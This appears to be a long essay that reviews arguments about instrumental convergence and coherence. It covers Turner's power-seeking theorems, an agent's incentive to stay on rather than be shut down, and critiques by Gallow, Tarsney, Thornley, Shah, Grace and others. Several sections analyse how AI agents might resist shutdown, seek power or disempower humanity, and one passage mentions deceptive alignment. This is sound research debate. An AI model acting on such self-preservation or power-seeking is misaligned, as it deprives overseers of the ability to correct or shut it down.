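Turner's example is an agent that flips one pixel per step on a small black-and-white screen, and dies if it flips the first pixel at the first step. On a four-pixel screen with 50 steps, surviving allows 4⁴⁹ observation histories (about 3 × 10²⁹), while dying allows one. For state-based rewards, he compares only the final images and counts 16 for surviving and 1 for dying. (An agent that must flip exactly one pixel per step can reach only 8 of the 16 by the last step, but that hardly affects the comparison.) If utility also depends on the agent's actions, surviving and dying allow equally many histories. Turner concluded that instrumental convergence is strong for observation histories, moderate for state-based rewards and absent for action-observation histories.

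In the third class, resisting shutdown is optimal with probability ½, and in every later choice between two actions, each is also equally likely to be optimal. If gaining power takes ten particular choices in a row, all ten are optimal for only one goal in 1,024. Turner expected optimal behaviour in this class to look like random twitching, and Shah's function for the twitching robot belongs to the class.

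Small changes to the example move it from one row to another. If the camera also shows the agent's finger on the button, the images reveal the presses, so the second row becomes the third. Turner noted that reversible laws of nature have a similar effect on state-based utility if the agent sees the complete state. Reversibility had also troubled Ngo.

A commenter gave the example of a chess program that scored positions at random and played against itself, looking further ahead on one side than on the other. The side that looked further ahead consistently won. The highest of many random scores tends to be higher than the highest of a few, so its search favoured moves that led to many possible positions. Those moves gave its pieces more freedom, which is useful for winning, even though the scores contained no information about chess.

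### What coherent preferences then imply

Turner then applied the count to the debate about coherence. If an agent's preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, renaming the outcomes permutes its utilities. So if 8/9 of the utility functions in an orbit favour staying on, 8/9 of the corresponding preference orderings do too. He inferred that where the theorems apply, learning that an agent is coherent is evidence that it will stay alive and keep its options open, although coherence over action-observation histories is not evidence of any particular behaviour.

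This is compatible with Shah's argument, because a coherent agent could still behave in any way. Defenders of coherence arguments can say that some behaviour is unlikely, rather than impossible. But the 8/9 probability depends on treating all nine arrangements of the best value as equally likely, which the axioms don't require.

Demski thought Turner's result could be pretty important. He had never known how to engage with the debate about goal-directedness, partly because the idea was so vague, and he saw something of a stalemate between people who thought the distinction between goal-directed and other behaviour mattered and people who didn't. Turner's result separated coherent preferences that mostly lead to the behaviour people expect of agents from coherent preferences that lead to noise. Demski considered this a plausible formal stand-in for the distinction, though he wasn't sure how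 it should advance the debate. One difficulty is that it distinguishes classes of utility functions rather than individual agents. If the lamp agent stays on and picks red three times, a function from any of the three classes could explain its behaviour.

### Who chooses the states

In an exchange with Turner, the commenter who raised the case of the hall also objected that the count depends on the model. Any environment can be given a device that logs the agent's actions and affects nothing else. Every sequence of actions then leads to a different state. If the agent always has the same number of actions available and rewards are independent and random, all states are equally powerful. The commenter argued that it would be absurd if adding a logger removed an agent's reasons to avoid shutdown.

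Turner replied that the effect need not disappear. If the rewards were random over the original states, the same rewards in the new model don't depend on the log, so the count doesn't change. The effect disappears only if someone draws new rewards that can depend on the log. A logger in the next room doesn't affect an agent that cares about the lamp's colour, but a random goal over logged states will nearly always depend on the log.

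The reply preserves the theorem, but only by assuming something about what agents care about, as using coarse states also does. Turner more or less acknowledged this when he said he expected instrumental convergence in practice because the goals people want to give an AI have a lot of structure and aren't random preferences over logs.

The modeller also decides what happens after shutdown. If the agent has no actions after shutdown, the third row of the table has 8 histories against 1, and the probability goes back up to 8/9. Whether an agent can still act after shutdown is hardly a fact about its goals, but it determines whether the class favours survival at all.

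### Optimal policies and trained agents

Ngo objected to the reliance on optimal policies. He told Turner that thinking about them was misguided, because in anything like the real world they are impossibly complex and would need infinite computing power. A human optimised for reproduction, for instance, would presumably be born knowing vast amounts of information, from which we can learn nothing about how people behave. Turner defended the theorems as a simplification, like the physicist's spherical cow. Ngo replied that the simplification changed what was being modelled, as if the cow had infinite weight and the model really described gravitational collapse.

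Turner later wrote that Ngo had been very right, and that failing to listen had been a serious error that made his work much less useful. In 2023 he described his essay on observation histories as "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". By then he thought he had confused reward with utility. Training uses reward to change a neural network, but the trained network need not want reward or pursue whatever the reward function scores highly. An orbit of reward functions is therefore not a list of the goals that trained agents might have. He still thinks the theorems show something interesting about agents that plan by using their own utility function to compare outcomes.

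In 2022 Turner and Tadepalli dropped the assumption of optimality. They considered various ways of making decisions, including random choice and choices based on learning, and found that many are retargetable, which roughly means that changing some setting can redirect the agent from one set of outcomes to another. They proved that retargetability is enough for a tendency to seek power, since a larger set of outcomes offers more targets. The settings can be anything that shapes the agent's choices, so the result avoids the confusion about reward, but someone still has to decide how likely each setting is.

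### Gallow's random desires

The philosopher Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, starts from the same ignorance and reaches a less alarming conclusion. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, and represents its desires by assigning a number to each complete way the world could be. He draws each number independently at random from a distribution symmetric around the same mean. He then checks the philosopher Nick Bostrom's predictions that such an agent would protect itself and its goals, improve its own mind, develop technology and gather resources.

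In a single decision between two options, Sia is as likely to prefer the first as the second, whatever they are. The difference between their expected utilities is a weighted sum of independent symmetric variables, so it is equally likely to be positive or negative. Knowing that one option is "acquire resources" doesn't help predict her choice.

With three or more options, if the utilities of worlds are normally distributed, Sia is slightly more likely to choose options that leave less to chance. Suppose two options have certain results and a third is a fair coin toss between two other worlds. The toss's expected utility is the average of two random numbers, which tends to be closer to the middle, so the toss is best about 30% of the time and each of the others about 35%. Gallow sees no reason to think that resources or technology generally leave less to chance. Becoming smarter might leave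 more to chance, because the present Sia might find a smarter Sia harder to predict.

Sequences of decisions produce larger biases. Suppose Sia sees a different prize on each of five days, and the game ends when she takes one. The first day's prize is her favourite with probability 1/5, so she waits with probability 4/5. She also tends to protect her desires. Suppose changing them would commit her to prize a, while keeping them would let her choose between a and b. She changes them only if she prefers getting a with changed desires to getting either a or b with her current ones, which has probability 1/3.

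The bias towards having more choices later is close to what Turner found, but Gallow denies that it amounts to self-preservation. In his example, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same choice again. With at most nine rounds she has ten plans, and nine of them begin with pulling the trigger, although playing every round gives her less than a one in five chance of surviving. The nine plans leave more to chance, which counts against each of them, but together they easily outweigh the safe one.

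Gallow also objects that Turner's model, like that of Benson-Tilsen and Soares, leaves out which action the agent chose. A model of an agent's desires should allow for one that loves calculating the digits of π and dislikes interrupting that work to disempower humanity. Gallow therefore lets the worlds include Sia's choices. Turner's action-observation histories also include the agent's choices, but there the bias towards staying on disappeared, whereas Gallow's method would give the lamp agent an 8/9 probability of staying on. The two differ here only in how they treat what follows shutdown. For Gallow, Sia makes no choices after shutdown, so only one of her nine plans involves shutting down, while Turner counts eight sequences of useless presses after shutdown.

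### Tarsney's random utilities

Tarsney replied to Gallow and other sceptics in 2025 by trying to assume as little as possible. His agents face finite decision trees and have utilities over the final outcomes. The utilities can come from any distribution that treats the outcomes alike, that rules out no region of possible utility functions, and that gives zero probability to valuing every outcome equally. He drops Gallow's requirement that the utilities be independent and the original power-seeking paper's requirement that utility be a sum of rewards.

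Power here means having more lotteries to choose from. An option might offer more of them in four senses, which support different predictions:

| The more powerful option offers | A random agent is |
|---|---|
| Every lottery the other does, and more | more likely to choose it |
| Every lottery the other does, with room to spare in every direction | certain to choose it |
| A relabelled copy of the other's lotteries, and more | at least as likely to choose it |
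| A relabelled copy, with room to spare in every direction | more likely to choose it |

The third prediction is weak because the extra lotteries may not change any agent's choice. Suppose going up gives three outcomes probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down offers a choice between two lotteries, with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, or 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. The first of these is the lottery from going up with the first two outcomes swapped, and the second is extra. An agent that prefers the first outcome to the second still goes up, and an agent with the opposite preference would have gone down even without the extra lottery.

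These results support the prediction that agents will try to survive, assuming that a living agent could get the same outcomes as a dead one by doing nothing. Tarsney calls this assumption a modest idealisation. It fails for the lamp agent, which can't produce a black screen while it stays on, so only the third row applies to that agent.

Gallow warned that some definitions of power make its usefulness trivial, just as birthday candles are trivially useful if having them has no downside. Tarsney admits that his first two results are elementary, but points out that they imply more than a preference, since every random agent will accept some small risk of a bad outcome to get an option that is better in the second sense.

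Tarsney doubts that power predicts much because no measure of power can both rank every pair of options and predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. Suppose there are four outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest.

| Agent | Can rule one out | Can favour one |
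|---|---|---|
| Content with three outcomes (1, 1, 1, 0) | 1 | 5/6 |
| Content with only one outcome (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easily pleased agent chooses the first option and the demanding one chooses the second. A distribution of agents can be symmetric across the four outcomes and still consist almost entirely of either kind, so symmetry doesn't determine which sort of power most agents want.

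The gap matters less when an agent could gain absolute power. Whatever an agent wants, it can do no better than being able to bring about any outcome with certainty, and near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney therefore expects the theory to predict most about agents with a real chance of dominating everybody else. The theory may predict very little in a world of many rivals, where seeking power is risky and closes off other options.

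Tarsney leaves open whether agents that also have preferences about their own actions would still lean towards power, a question Turner's classes help to answer. Tarsney suspects that they may, since a random aversion to seeking power is no more likely than a random attraction to it. Suppose the lamp agent's utility is the sum of a random value for what it sees and a random value for what it presses, and that presses still count after shutdown. The probability that staying on is best then lies between 1/2 and 8/9, and approaches 1/2 as the presses matter more. So Tarsney's suspicion is right for this agent as long as what it sees matters to it at all.

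### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that even a successful theorem would leave most of the argument for catastrophe unproved. He distinguishes three claims: that power would help agents achieve their goals, that they will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to permanently disempower humanity. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but that he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. Gallow similarly says that becoming a billionaire would help him but isn't worth the effort.

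This criticism works well against informal arguments that treat each goal separately. A utility function in Turner's sense already covers everything the agent cares about, so if it ranks robbing the bank highest, the agent robs the bank. But if outcomes list only the agent's final bank balance, no permutation of their values can express a dislike of robbery. The theorem's conclusion is also modest, since the lamp agent takes nothing from anyone by staying on.

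### What could justify a count

Counting all permutations equally gives three different answers in the lamp example, because treating colours equally is different from treating sequences of images equally. The usual defence of the rule is that someone who knows nothing about an agent's goals has no reason to expect it to favour one outcome over another. But the answer still depends on how the outcomes are listed. Someone equally ignorant about the weather could give rain a probability of 1/2 by listing "rain" and "dry", or 2/3 by listing "drizzle", "downpour" and "dry".

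Turner proves his result for every orbit without using probabilities, but making predictions from it requires knowing how likely the counted functions are. In reply to Turner, the commenter who proposed the logger suggested weighting each reward function by the chance of meeting an AI that pursues it, which would probably favour simple functions. That is the right weighting, but it depends on how people build AI systems and can't be derived from the mathematics of permutations.

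None of these writers claims to have measured how the goals of real AI agents are distributed. Turner and colleagues mention that people may not know exactly what reward a system will optimise. Gallow assumes random desires for the sake of argument, but accepts as fair the objection that an AI trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task. Tarsney says he has given no reason to think the goals of real AI agents are anything like randomly generated.

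Suppose developers have a 0.9 probability of giving the lamp agent a goal that makes shutting down best whenever they want it off, and that a failure leaves it with a random goal. The probability that it stays on against their wishes is then 0.1 × 8/9, or about 9%, if the random goal is over observation histories, and 5% if it is over action-observation histories with useless presses included. Lowering their success rate from 0.9 to 0.5 would multiply either figure by five.

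## Reasons to expect AI goals to fall in a restricted class

To predict anything about a real AI from a class of utility functions, we need a reason to think its goals belong to that class. Shah wrote out the argument he was criticising as two steps. The first, which Shah marked with a question mark, should explain why an advanced AI would satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms with world-states as its outcomes. The second is that such an agent would seek survival and resources.

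He doubted that the axioms could fill the gap by themselves. An AI that is dangerous in our world would presumably be just as dangerous in a world without chance, where the axioms require only a transitive ranking of outcomes, and it would be odd if such a ranking were enough to make a machine take over the world. Other writers have tried to fill the gap by appealing to the need to avoid exploitation, pressure on inconsistent agents to reform, simplicity, and the way developers train AI.

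### Resources

Wentworth thought it wildly misleading to say that all behaviour maximises expected utility. In his view, a coherence theorem starts from some notion of resources and shows that an agent which doesn't waste them acts like an expected-utility maximiser. The twitching robot fits this scheme only if we choose a trivial notion of resources, under which nothing it does counts as waste. But real systems have limited resources. Even the bacterium *E. coli* has to use them efficiently as it searches for food, and Wentworth expected coherence theorems to yield predictions about it that experiments could prove wrong.

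Shah answered that this adds two assumptions. The agent must have no preferences about how the resource is used, and it must care about other things that the resource can affect. If the traveller who circled three cities cares about money only for the food and shelter it will buy, her $150 bought her nothing she wanted. If she also enjoys train rides, the first assumption fails. The second fails for the twitching robot, because saved electricity couldn't get it anything it wants.

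Shah granted that the right assumptions are often obvious for a particular system. He was objecting to the abstract argument, which assumes only that the AI is intelligent. Wentworth called this a fair answer and thought they basically agreed, but he believed many readers had come away from Shah's essay thinking that coherence arguments are much harder to apply than they really are.

Even if we grant both assumptions, the resulting class is wider than the state-based one. The agent that wants two beads of the same colour can place no value on money for its own sake, and never waste any, while still caring about the order and combination of its picks. The assumption about resources limits what an agent can value for its own sake, but it doesn't imply that the rest of the agent's utility function depends only on states or is a sum.

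### Thornley's missing theorem

*There are no coherence theorems*, by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, disputes the first step of the coherence argument by going through the results that AI safety researchers usually cite. Neither Savage's theorem nor von Neumann and Morgenstern's mentions losses. Dutch book arguments, in which a bettor accepts a set of bets that guarantee a loss, constrain beliefs, not preferences. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

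Thornley's main doubt is about completeness. Suppose a woman must choose between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer the egg. If she still prefers neither, she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, which the completeness axiom rules out.

Even with a gap, she can avoid losing money by never choosing anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. Without this rule, she could trade the egg and the dollar for the album, then the album for the egg alone, and end up a dollar poorer. The rule stops her at the album, because she likes the egg alone less than the egg with the dollar, which she has turned down. Keeping the album doesn't go against her preferences, because she doesn't prefer the egg to it. Thornley proves that this holds in general if the agent's strict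 preferences are transitive and it knows in advance which trades it will be offered.

His example also bears on state-based utility. Suppose that whenever the woman comes fresh to a choice between the album and an egg, with or without the dollar, she sometimes takes one and sometimes the other. A utility function over what she ends up with would have to value each egg the same as the album, and so value the two eggs equally. Yet she always takes the egg with the dollar over the egg without it. No utility function over final possessions fits her choices, although she never loses anything she values. (One would fit if the final state recorded what she had turned down, but then the restriction would exclude much less.)

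Shah replied with a short theorem. Suppose an agent has a price it would pay to switch between any two possible worlds, and no series of switches can drain its money. If it would pay to go from world 1 to world 2, and from world 2 to world 3, it can't also be willing to go from world 3 back to world 1 for free. Shah acknowledged that the theorem assumes completeness, since the agent has a price for every switch. Thornley accepted the theorem but pointed out that it rules out only circular preferences, which is much less than showing that the agent maximizes expected utility. Another commenter called Thornley's title plainly wrong and wanted a more compelling case against completeness.

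In the end, Shah and Thornley agreed about what the theorems prove but disagreed about whether earlier authors had made an error or only left out an assumption. Shah thought the important point they had left out was instead that coherence arguments can't establish that an AI will have preferences at all, although other arguments might.

### What immunity to exploitation is worth

In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) asks whether capable AI systems would avoid such losses even where the trap exists. Yudkowsky expected that the processes that make agents capable would also remove these losses, but Bales thinks that full immunity has small benefits and considerable downsides.

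To profit from an AI's circular preferences, someone must know about them, want to exploit them, and have the goods the AI would trade for. Such a person could usually use another method, such as a fraudster's false information, an investor's better knowledge of the market, or the economic power that some employers have. Perfectly consistent preferences protect against none of these. The effort spent on removing every inconsistency could instead go into teaching the AI about finance. Maximising expected utility exactly is also computationally intractable if the agent describes the world in enough detail, so an AI could at best approximate it.

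An inconsistent AI also might not want its successors to be consistent. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A successor with transitive preferences has to drop one of these, and might prefer A to C instead. The successor would then give something up to replace C with A, which the first AI considers worse.

Company boards show that competition doesn't always remove such cycles. Suppose three directors rank three plans as follows:

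| Director | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | X | Y | Z |
| Bob | Y | Z | X |
| Carol | Z | X | Y |

In Bales's example, a board of three directors decides by majority vote. Alice and Carol prefer X to Y, Alice and Bob prefer Y to Z, and Bob and Carol prefer Z to X. The board's preferences therefore form a cycle, even though each director's are consistent. Firms in highly competitive markets still decide by majority vote, so Bales infers that the danger of inconsistent preferences is small in practice or that voting has benefits that outweigh it. He doesn't treat the example as decisive, and a board is an odd analogy for a single machine.

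Nobody has found a series of trades, even in theory, that guarantees a loss to an agent that violates the continuity axiom. The closest case is an agent that would pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some disaster, and the same amount to avoid a 1% risk, a 0.1% risk, and so on without end. That agent may be wasting its money, but each penny removes some risk. Bales gives the example of an AI that violates continuity because it regards the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad.

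He still draws the weaker conclusion that pressure for competence will probably push AI systems towards approximating expected-utility maximisers, especially in situations that are common and carry a serious risk of exploitation. But he accepts Shah's point that this predicts no behaviour until someone restricts the utility functions and defends the restriction. Doing so requires real knowledge about AI, whereas the argument was originally attractive because it seemed to require hardly any.

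### Grace's case for a pressure towards coherence

Grace grants that any behaviour could be coherent, but asks what is likely. Her argument depends on a distinction between looking coherent and being coherent. For example, two couples might be sitting in parked cars. One couple is enjoying the afternoon. The other couple is stuck because one of them wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim, and neither will give in. Both cars stay parked for now, but only the second couple has a reason to change something.

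She applies this to an imaginary shopping assistant. It buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then accepts a dollar off for going only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week and can't attend the morning classes that the upgrade was for. An observer could interpret the assistant as wanting exactly this series of purchases. But if it really wants the user to have money and a good membership, and weighs the two differently from one purchase to the next, it has a reason to change. Its makers also have a reason to fix it if they notice, and a rival assistant without the fault might drive it out of business.

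Grace then offers four hypotheses about what reform would do, which she calls initially plausible:

- A reformed agent will resemble what it was before, with less internal conflict.
- Coherent strategies waste less, so on average they push harder towards some goal.
- As individual agents become more coherent, they will therefore generally become more goal-directed, and it won't be a matter of chance which way each one moves.
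- Reform will rarely produce anything like the twitching robot.

For example, an agent might trade one red ball for ten blue ones and also trade fifteen blue balls for one red, losing five blue balls each time it makes both trades. Grace expects such an agent to settle on an exchange rate of about twelve blue balls to one red. She doesn't expect it to come to value one particular sequence of trades, or to lose interest in balls and want something unrelated, such as riding a dolphin.

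The first hypothesis matters most, and it limits what the others can show about classes of utility functions. Grace mentions an agent that values a red ball at fifteen blue ones on Tuesdays and ten on every other day. Its preferences don't conflict, so it has no internal reason to change them. Likewise, an AI that starts with a consistent aversion to lying should still have it after reform. Reform that preserves an agent's concerns will also preserve their form, whether they are about states, sums or conduct. Grace's fourth hypothesis rests partly on her expectation that AI systems will start out caring about ordinary things such as money, points and clicks. If they do, that starting point determines the class their utility functions fall in.

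The strength of this pressure is unknown. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written mainly by Grace, lists the conditions under which an agent would reform itself. The agent must detect the inconsistency, face a realistic enough chance of loss to prioritize the problem, and be able to change its own preferences. It must also treat the loss as a reason to change, when it might instead reason that each exchange was good, so the loss must be good too. The pressure may often be too weak to matter. Humans are still inconsistent in standard tests after hundreds of thousands of years, though Grace notes that engineers have sometimes quickly built what evolution took ages to produce.

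One objection to Grace is that it's unclear what an agent's real preferences are, if they aren't just a description of its behaviour. In a footnote, she ties them to a tendency to favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. A commenter sympathised, since nobody knows enough about minds to do better, but thought this made her argument vulnerable to Shah's objection again. If we infer preferences from behaviour, we can again find some that fit that behaviour. The couples in the cars avoid the problem only because we can ask them what they want.

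### Going in circles while thinking

Bales and Grace both describe losses that depend on somebody offering the trades. A participant in *I'm no longer sure that I buy dutch book arguments and this* suggested a version that needs no trader, in which the agent loses thinking time instead of money. Suppose an agent is deciding what to do and currently favours A. It thinks of B, prefers that, and switches. It then thinks of C, switches again, and notices that it prefers A to C. If nothing stops it, it will cycle through the three options forever. It would do better to treat them as equal and use the time to look for a fourth.

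This is the most convincing of the arguments from loss, because thinking uses resources for every agent that deliberates. It also answers Bales's point about traps that nobody will ever set. But it covers only cycles that arise within a single decision. The same participant acknowledged that inconsistent preferences over longer periods might be useful in evolutionary terms. For example, people who go from one relationship to the next may feel each time that they are moving towards something good, yet never endorse the overall pattern.

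The argument also doesn't restrict what A, B and C can be. They might be final states, whole histories or ways of keeping a promise, and an agent can get stuck between any of them. A commenter on Shah's essay went further and proposed that if an AI is even partly goal-directed, that part will tend to remove the rest. This would require the goal-directed part to be able to rewrite the others. An aversion to lying could just as well lead an AI to remove goals that tempt it to lie.

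### Simplicity

Demski gave a reason for his proposed restriction to simple utility functions in the same thread. To predict what people will do in an unfamiliar situation where they have time to think, he would rather assume that they have simple goals and a simple picture of the world than that they follow a simple set of habits. He thought people probably describe one another in terms of goals and beliefs because habits alone don't predict enough.

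Ngo agreed about the prediction but thought it favoured the everyday notion of a goal over utility theory. He compared utility theory to behaviourism, which he said was more formal than intuitive psychology but less correct. Demski replied that anyone who tried to make the everyday notion precise would end up with something like utility theory.

In another discussion, Ngo described a very simple agent that has no simple utility function. Suppose a robot walks towards its charger, but on a random 10% of its steps it tosses a coin to decide whether to go forwards or backwards. Its program needs only a few lines of code. The robot will walk backwards on about 5% of its steps, and any utility function that ranks its actual path above all others must specify which steps those were. This takes about 0.29 bits per step, or 290 bits for a thousand steps and 2,900 for ten thousand, so the utility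 function grows for as long as the robot runs, while the program stays the same length.

Ngo expected people to answer that we should describe the robot as pursuing a simple goal with a fixed rate of error. That seems right, and we can calculate when such a description is justified. Suppose we watch the robot take 20 steps, 18 of them towards the charger. If it wanted the charger and erred on 10% of its steps, this exact sequence would have probability 0.9¹⁸ × 0.1², or about 0.0015. If it didn't care where it went and chose at random, the probability would be one in 1,048,576. The first hypothesis makes the observations nearly 1,600 times as likely, which justifies a description up to about ten bits longer. This method also rules out the function that gives every outcome the same value, since it predicts nothing.

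Another participant proposed a different repair, in which histories carry notes such as "the agent chose this action at random". A utility function that counts these notes is as short as the program. Ngo objected that this would require notes for every possible way of thinking, and that it would be easier to reason about ways of thinking directly. The participant conceded that utility functions ought to be about consequences, but gave the example of a deontologist whose utility could be zero minus the badness of the sins it commits. This utility function concerns conduct, and given a list of sins, it is about as simple as a utility function can be.

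Simplicity therefore doesn't by itself favour state-based functions, and it may favour sums. Bales mentions a function that gives one point for each game of chess won. It doesn't restrict where or when the games take place or how many count, and adding any such restriction would lengthen its description. Turner similarly thought that among simple utility functions, those that lead to power-seeking might predominate. But "win the game you are now playing" is hardly longer than "win as many games as possible", and it gives an agent nothing to do once the game is over. Which goal is simpler also depends on the concepts the agent already has, so counting English words can't settle the question.

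### Training that grades outcomes

Years after Shah's essay appeared, Yudkowsky replied in a comment that it completely missed how the argument works. He argued that if developers train an AI in almost any environment that scores later outcomes, strategies that go in circles will score worse, so training will remove them. Natural selection also removes such strategies, which is why, in his view, most animals in daily life behave as if they had ranked desires. He considered it irrelevant that a preference for trading in circles is logically possible.

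For example, suppose a coding agent scores 1 if its program passes a set of tests, and this score is multiplied by 0.9 for every edit it made. Three edits that return the program to where it started multiply the final score by 0.9³, or 0.729. Each such loop cuts the agent's score by more than a quarter, so training will favour an agent that avoids them.

One participant replied that the argument has two parts and that Shah had only insisted on keeping both. The first is that outcomes are what matter to the agent, which needs a supporting reason. The second is that, if so, a sufficiently competent agent will behave in the feared ways. The participant thought Yudkowsky's comment gave a perfectly valid reason for the first part. Developers already use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether the AI reached the right answer, and they will probably apply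 it to longer and longer tasks. But that is a forecast about developers, and coherence arguments don't establish it. Competition between developers, or the carelessness of a few, could also supply the missing reason. Each of these reasons has counterarguments, and the participant wanted discussion to focus on them, because almost everything depends on whether AI systems will care only about outcomes.

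To show how much depends on this, the participant imagined a pretend stock market in a school. The pupils don't care about finishing with lots of play money, but they love to see prices hit their favourite funny numbers, so they leave easy profits untaken. Someone replied that these pupils would soon run out of money, and players with more consistent methods would then dominate the trading. That is true of the prices, but the pupils would still want what they wanted before, and the dispute about AI is over what the agents want. Unlike a market, developers can retrain or discard the systems that do badly. How far this favours pure concern for outcomes depends on how much other concerns worsen a system's performance.

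Some goals outside the restricted class don't lower an agent's score in training. Suppose one coding agent wants the tests to pass, and another wants this too but will never delete a file it didn't create. If no training task rewards deleting such files, the two get identical scores, so training stops both from going in circles but doesn't favor either one. Developers may also grade more than the result, for example by having people mark down rude or deceptive steps, and then caring about conduct improves an agent's score.

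Ngo raised a related possibility in his argument with Turner about optimal policies. Neural networks might be very good at learning rules of conduct and very bad at learning to plan for consequences. Agents trained on almost any reward would then learn to do well without acquiring the goals that lead to power-seeking. He also pointed out that an untrained network given a random reward would probably get stuck long before it formed anything like a goal. He offered the first idea only as a hypothesis, and it becomes less plausible as training tasks get longer and less predictable, because following rules without foresight works worst on such tasks.

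Yudkowsky's argument from training is still the strongest reason available, because it relies on what developers do. It supports the conclusion that AI agents will care substantially about later outcomes of the kinds graded in training, but not that they will care only about those outcomes. The argument is weakest in situations unlike those of training, where Bales also expects agents to approximate expected-utility maximisation least well.

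### Values that depend on context

*Contra "Strong Coherence"* rejects the expectation that learned values will form one fixed function. In a later discussion, its author argued that strong coherence is a very unnatural form for the behaviour of intelligent systems to take in the real world. Even if an agent can maximise expected utility, it doesn't follow that any agent will. If this is right, instrumental convergence needs rethinking, and so does the fear of deceptive alignment, in which an AI hides its real goal during training so as to pursue it later. The AI would have to hold on to that goal very firmly while training kept modifying it. The author admitted to being a beginner in machine learning and expected to have significantly different views on coherence within a year.

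A passage in Ngo's forum thread *ricraz's Shortform* describes how such values might work in a small child. The child has learned several influences on its choices, called shards, each active in certain situations. When the child sees a pouch of juice, the juice shard bids for plans that lead to juice, while another shard bids for plans that lead to a friendly adult. A child that kept turning back and forth between the juice and the adult would get neither, so learning generally eliminates such dithering. The child's planner has to combine the bids into one coherent plan.

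Coherence within a plan doesn't require a single utility function for the child's whole life. But it isn't obvious what the disagreement amounts to, because one can always write contextual values as a single function with the context as an input. For example, if an assistant prefers short answers in conversation and thorough ones when it writes code, a function v(context, answer) represents both preferences.

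The difference appears when the assistant can influence the context. If v assigns 10 to the best coding answer and 5 to the best conversational answer, an agent that maximises v will steer conversations towards code. An agent with merely contextual values has no such reason to do so, because its preferences rank answers within each context but not across contexts. In Thornley's terms, it has a preferential gap between contexts. That would make it considerably safer in some respects, since much of what people fear from AI is that it will rearrange the world to get more of what it values.

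Contextual values aren't safe in general, however. An agent that cares about something only in certain contexts can do a great deal of damage in those contexts. One forum contributor doubts that advanced minds need to be coherent at all, and expects to take up new projects without requiring them to fit the old ones. Even so, the contributor thinks it would probably be a serious mistake to treat doubts about coherence as a good argument against AI risk.

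### What the choices of language models can show

Researchers can look for evidence of a utility function in existing language models. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes described in short texts. They fitted a utility to each description and checked how well the utilities accounted for the choices. Larger models chose more consistently, with fewer circular preferences, and valued gambles closer to the average value of the possible results.

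This is evidence that models can acquire consistent preferences without anybody designing a utility function for them, which counts against the strongest claims about contextual values. But the method treats anything a short text describes as an outcome, including states, events and people's actions. A consistent ranking of these outcomes fits a utility function over histories just as well as one over states. The method also forces models to choose even when they have no preference. Distinguishing indifference from a preferential gap would require improving one option slightly, as with the egg and the dollar, and checking whether the model then reliably chooses it.

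One could test directly for the restricted classes. For the final-state reading, describe two histories with exactly the same ending, including everybody's memories, where one contains a lie that everyone has since forgotten. A model whose utility depends only on the final state must be indifferent between them. For a sum over moments, go back to the woman who may promise on Monday to help a friend and may help on Tuesday, and offer a choice between two coin tosses:

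| Toss | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | She promises and helps | She does neither |
| 2 | She promises and doesn't help | She helps without having promised |

Both tosses give an even chance of a promise on Monday and an even chance of help on Tuesday. If utility is a value for Monday plus a value for Tuesday, the two tosses are equally good. A model that reliably prefers the first toss, perhaps because the second may end in a broken promise, doesn't have a utility function of that form. But this result would only cover what the model chooses when someone describes the options to it, and an agent working on a long task might choose differently.

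It is also unclear what a model's stated preferences refer to. In the discussion of *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, one participant took a conversation with Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, as evidence of a preference about the world. Another replied that nobody knows whether that preference concerns the world or only the model's own sense data, and that no publicly known training technique gives people good reason to trust it on this point. A model's answers can't easily settle this, because a model that cared only about appearances would usually give the same answers. The distinction affects which class the goal belongs to. In the lamp example, random goals about camera images favoured staying on more often than random goals about the colours themselves.
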